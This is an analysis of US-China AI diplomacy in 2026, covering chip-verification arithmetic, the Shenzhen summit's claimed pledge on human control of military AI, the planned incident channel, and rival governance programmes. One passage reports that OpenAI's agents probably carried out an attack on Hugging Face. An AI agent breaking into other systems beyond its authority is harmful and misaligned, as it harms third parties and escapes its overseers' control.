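If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips were being used to break an agreement, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors could therefore monitor a huge data centre by testing a few hundred chips. But the scheme would need tamper-resistant hardware, and Chinese officials would have to trust that American chips weren't also transmitting their secrets.

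Sampling doesn't help with chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If each H100 ran at 40 per cent of its top speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the number required would be

6.6 × 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6) = about 21,000 chips

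The uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled is about 60 times as large as 21,000 H100s. With their servers and cooling, that many H100s would draw around 30 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary large data centre, so satellites might not pick them out. Much larger training runs would be easier to find.

Data, algorithms and weights are harder still to monitor, because people can copy them without leaving a trace. Inspectors can download a model to confirm that a company has published it, but they can't confirm that the company has no better model in private, or that everyone has deleted a model banned by treaty. Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on chips. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow abilities that take nine times as much compute today.

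A promise to keep people in charge of weapons would be very hard to check, because the difference between human and automatic control can be a software setting.

### From Geneva to the September dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

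Biden and Xi produced a more definite result when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They set up no way to check that the other side complies, but neither has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine.

The current AI dialogue came out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. China's Commerce Ministry says they held the first session during talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, although Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November round the inaugural one. Bessent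 and He are senior and meet often, which should help, but the arrangement also exposes the AI dialogue to tariff disputes.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

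Trump said he had spent little time on AI with Xi, and that they had mostly discussed his new name for it, according to *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report from An ninh Thủ đô. He also said he would rather not combine the two countries' AI development while the United States was so far ahead.

Bessent's plans are more substantial. He has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In November he said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

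### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The strongest claim about what they agreed on AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

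These are two different standards. Taken literally, the first would rule out defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. The second would allow those guns and might change very little, since governments don't start major operations without a person deciding to. Bessent didn't explain which one the leaders meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

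China's account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said, but it doesn't mention the military, and it describes what Xi called for, not what both men agreed to.

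The leaders did release a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, but it doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, which cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The three countries promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said the declaration wouldn't force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

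| Account | What it has on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans involved in military decisions, and in any major operation | Television interview |
| Trump | Both leaders want moderate safety rules | Television interview |
| Chinese government | Guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Published summary of Xi's remarks |
| Declaration with Russia | Nothing | Joint text |

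CNA reported Trump's comment and noted that the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting. VOA later found that none of the written statements included the military agreement. If both governments confirmed it, the agreement would cover much more than the nuclear statement of 2024. Without a text, officials from either country could later deny it or define "major" as they liked.

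Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) reports that the main themes include new technologies, deregulation and energy security, so AI could come up. Neither article mentions plans for an AI agreement.

### Whether the warning channel works

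The channel probably isn't operating yet. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, an article compiled from other outlets' reports, cites several people familiar with the discussions who said just before the Shenzhen meeting that the channel was not operational and that senior officials were contacting one another directly instead. HeadTopics isn't a strong source, but Bessent also described the channel that month as something the countries were still setting up, and neither government seems to have announced since then that it has opened.

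The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers clearly concerns both countries, but an accident at one country's laboratory may not concern the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, suggests that such unauthorised access is a likely trigger for using the channel. He says that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

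China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In the United States, the rules for AI developers come mainly from states such as California, which has its own deadlines and reporting office. The federal government could therefore learn of an accident later than California does. Companies may not know what has happened, either. OpenAI says it realised about a week after the July attack on Hugging Face that its agents had probably carried it out. A warning that arrives a week late can't stop the attack, but it can still keep a government from blaming the wrong country.

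The governments also need to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Using these channels regularly for minor incidents would help, because officials would know whom to call and have some idea of how the other side behaves.

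### Rival international programmes

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Most UN members are developing countries, and many have more to gain from access to AI than from rules that keep it scarce. Trump told leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. American officials prefer to work with chosen partners and sell them American technology.

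Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is a statement of principles and has no members. The 2025 action plan is a list of non-binding proposals. At its launch in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China said the organization would be open to all countries and would work on joint research, standards and help for poorer members. The proposal didn't give the organization power to inspect laboratories or limit what they build. The World Data Organization in Beijing is a non-governmental body for companies, research institutes and others that work with data, so it can't make rules for states.

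An American executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps to finance and promote those it selects. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips and AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain have signed it, and India joined later.

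The Quad, a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, has its own programme. The Los Angeles Times reports that in November Trump announced more than $85 million for AI in the region. That is about 7 per cent of the reported value of Tencent's deal to rent chips in Japan, so it won't change the balance of computing power.

The UN's two new AI bodies include both countries but have little power. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 and restricted their work to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It summarises research once a year and may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary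 at the end of each meeting.

| Body or programme | Who takes part | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Any country that joins | Joint projects and standards |
| World Data Organization | Companies, institutes and other bodies | None over states |
| American AI exports programme | American-led groups of companies and foreign buyers | Loans, promotion, help with licences |
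| Pax Silica | United States and selected partners | None that bind |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from around the world | Publishes assessments |
| UN dialogue | All UN members | Discussion only |

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Two of the panel's 40 experts are still American. The panel could be useful to the American and Chinese governments because it gives them a description of the risks that neither of them wrote. But it cannot demand data from companies, so it will know only what they choose to disclose about unreleased models.

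In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution. Agreement was easy because neither resolution required countries to stop any of their existing activities.

### Countries in between

About a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies can use is in other countries, much of it in South-east Asia. An agreement that covered only Chinese and American territory would miss this capacity, and inspectors would need permission from governments outside the bilateral talks to check it.

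Those governments already have to deal with American rules they didn't write. Under the November chip rule, a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia may have to give up Chinese customers who have reserved space for years. Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington in July 2025 by requiring companies to give notice before re-exporting American AI chips. BIS still included Malaysia on the list of higher-risk countries, which gives other governments less reason to volunteer similar controls.

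Host countries have some bargaining power because American companies need their land and electricity. They can also offer their own inspections in return for a more reliable supply of chips. Some might turn to Huawei if Washington asked for too much, although Huawei has few chips to spare.

Neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a Chinese open-weight model that a ministry or company has already downloaded. The user can adapt it to a local language and keep sensitive data in the country. But nobody else is responsible for monitoring the model, so the country needs its own experts to test it for weaknesses and political bias. The country also needs chips to run the model, and it relies on the Chinese laboratory to keep publishing better versions. An American package may come with a stronger model and more support, but the buyer can use it only as long as the supplier allows.

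Singapore has avoided choosing between the United States and China. It hosts data centres for foreign customers and has signed the Pax Silica declaration, and in 2025 its national AI programme built a language model for South-east Asia on Alibaba's Qwen. Other countries can also combine American chips with Chinese models, unless the United States makes access to its chips conditional on rejecting those models. That condition would be hard to enforce, because a downloaded model can run on a private server without anyone abroad knowing.

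### Whether chip controls undermine safety talks

There is a good argument that American technology restrictions make it harder for the two countries to agree on AI safety. Asking China to trust the United States on safety while restricting its access to technology gives China reason to suspect that safety is an excuse. China has let other disputes stop security talks before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials also used the Geneva meeting on AI to complain about the technology restrictions.

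The events of November 2026 only partly fit this argument. Three days after Washington announced its new chip rule, Xi still met Trump and called for more cooperation on AI risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

US chip export controls may have made the AI talks less productive. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed after the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see the administration fighting internally and didn't know whom to talk to. On her account, the confusion in Washington did as much harm as the controls. But McGuire, who supports the controls, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the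 most the two countries can agree to, because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. If he is right, lifting the controls wouldn't produce a much better agreement.

Export controls could also make a future agreement harder to verify. Smuggled chips are missing from official counts, and as China replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, American sales records will cover less of its compute. The November rule could make verification easier for data centres abroad, because suppliers now have to find out who uses them.

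Supporters of the export controls reply that the controls give Washington something to trade. Export rules can be traded, since the United States suspended one in 2025 as part of the trade truce. But the controls can't work as a bargaining chip when American officials say they won't negotiate with China over them and the administration has approved H200 sales without publicly getting any safety commitment in return.

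Washington would also need to offer something Beijing wants. Beijing has turned away most of the H200s it was allowed to buy, so offering more licences for them would achieve little. A concession on chipmaking equipment would be worth more to it. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict such equipment further, is probably a "pretty big red line" for China. The administration could, for example, offer to oppose the bill in return for inspections of large data centres. That would give up a possible new restriction without loosening the existing ones that hold Huawei back, though the administration couldn't promise how Congress would vote.
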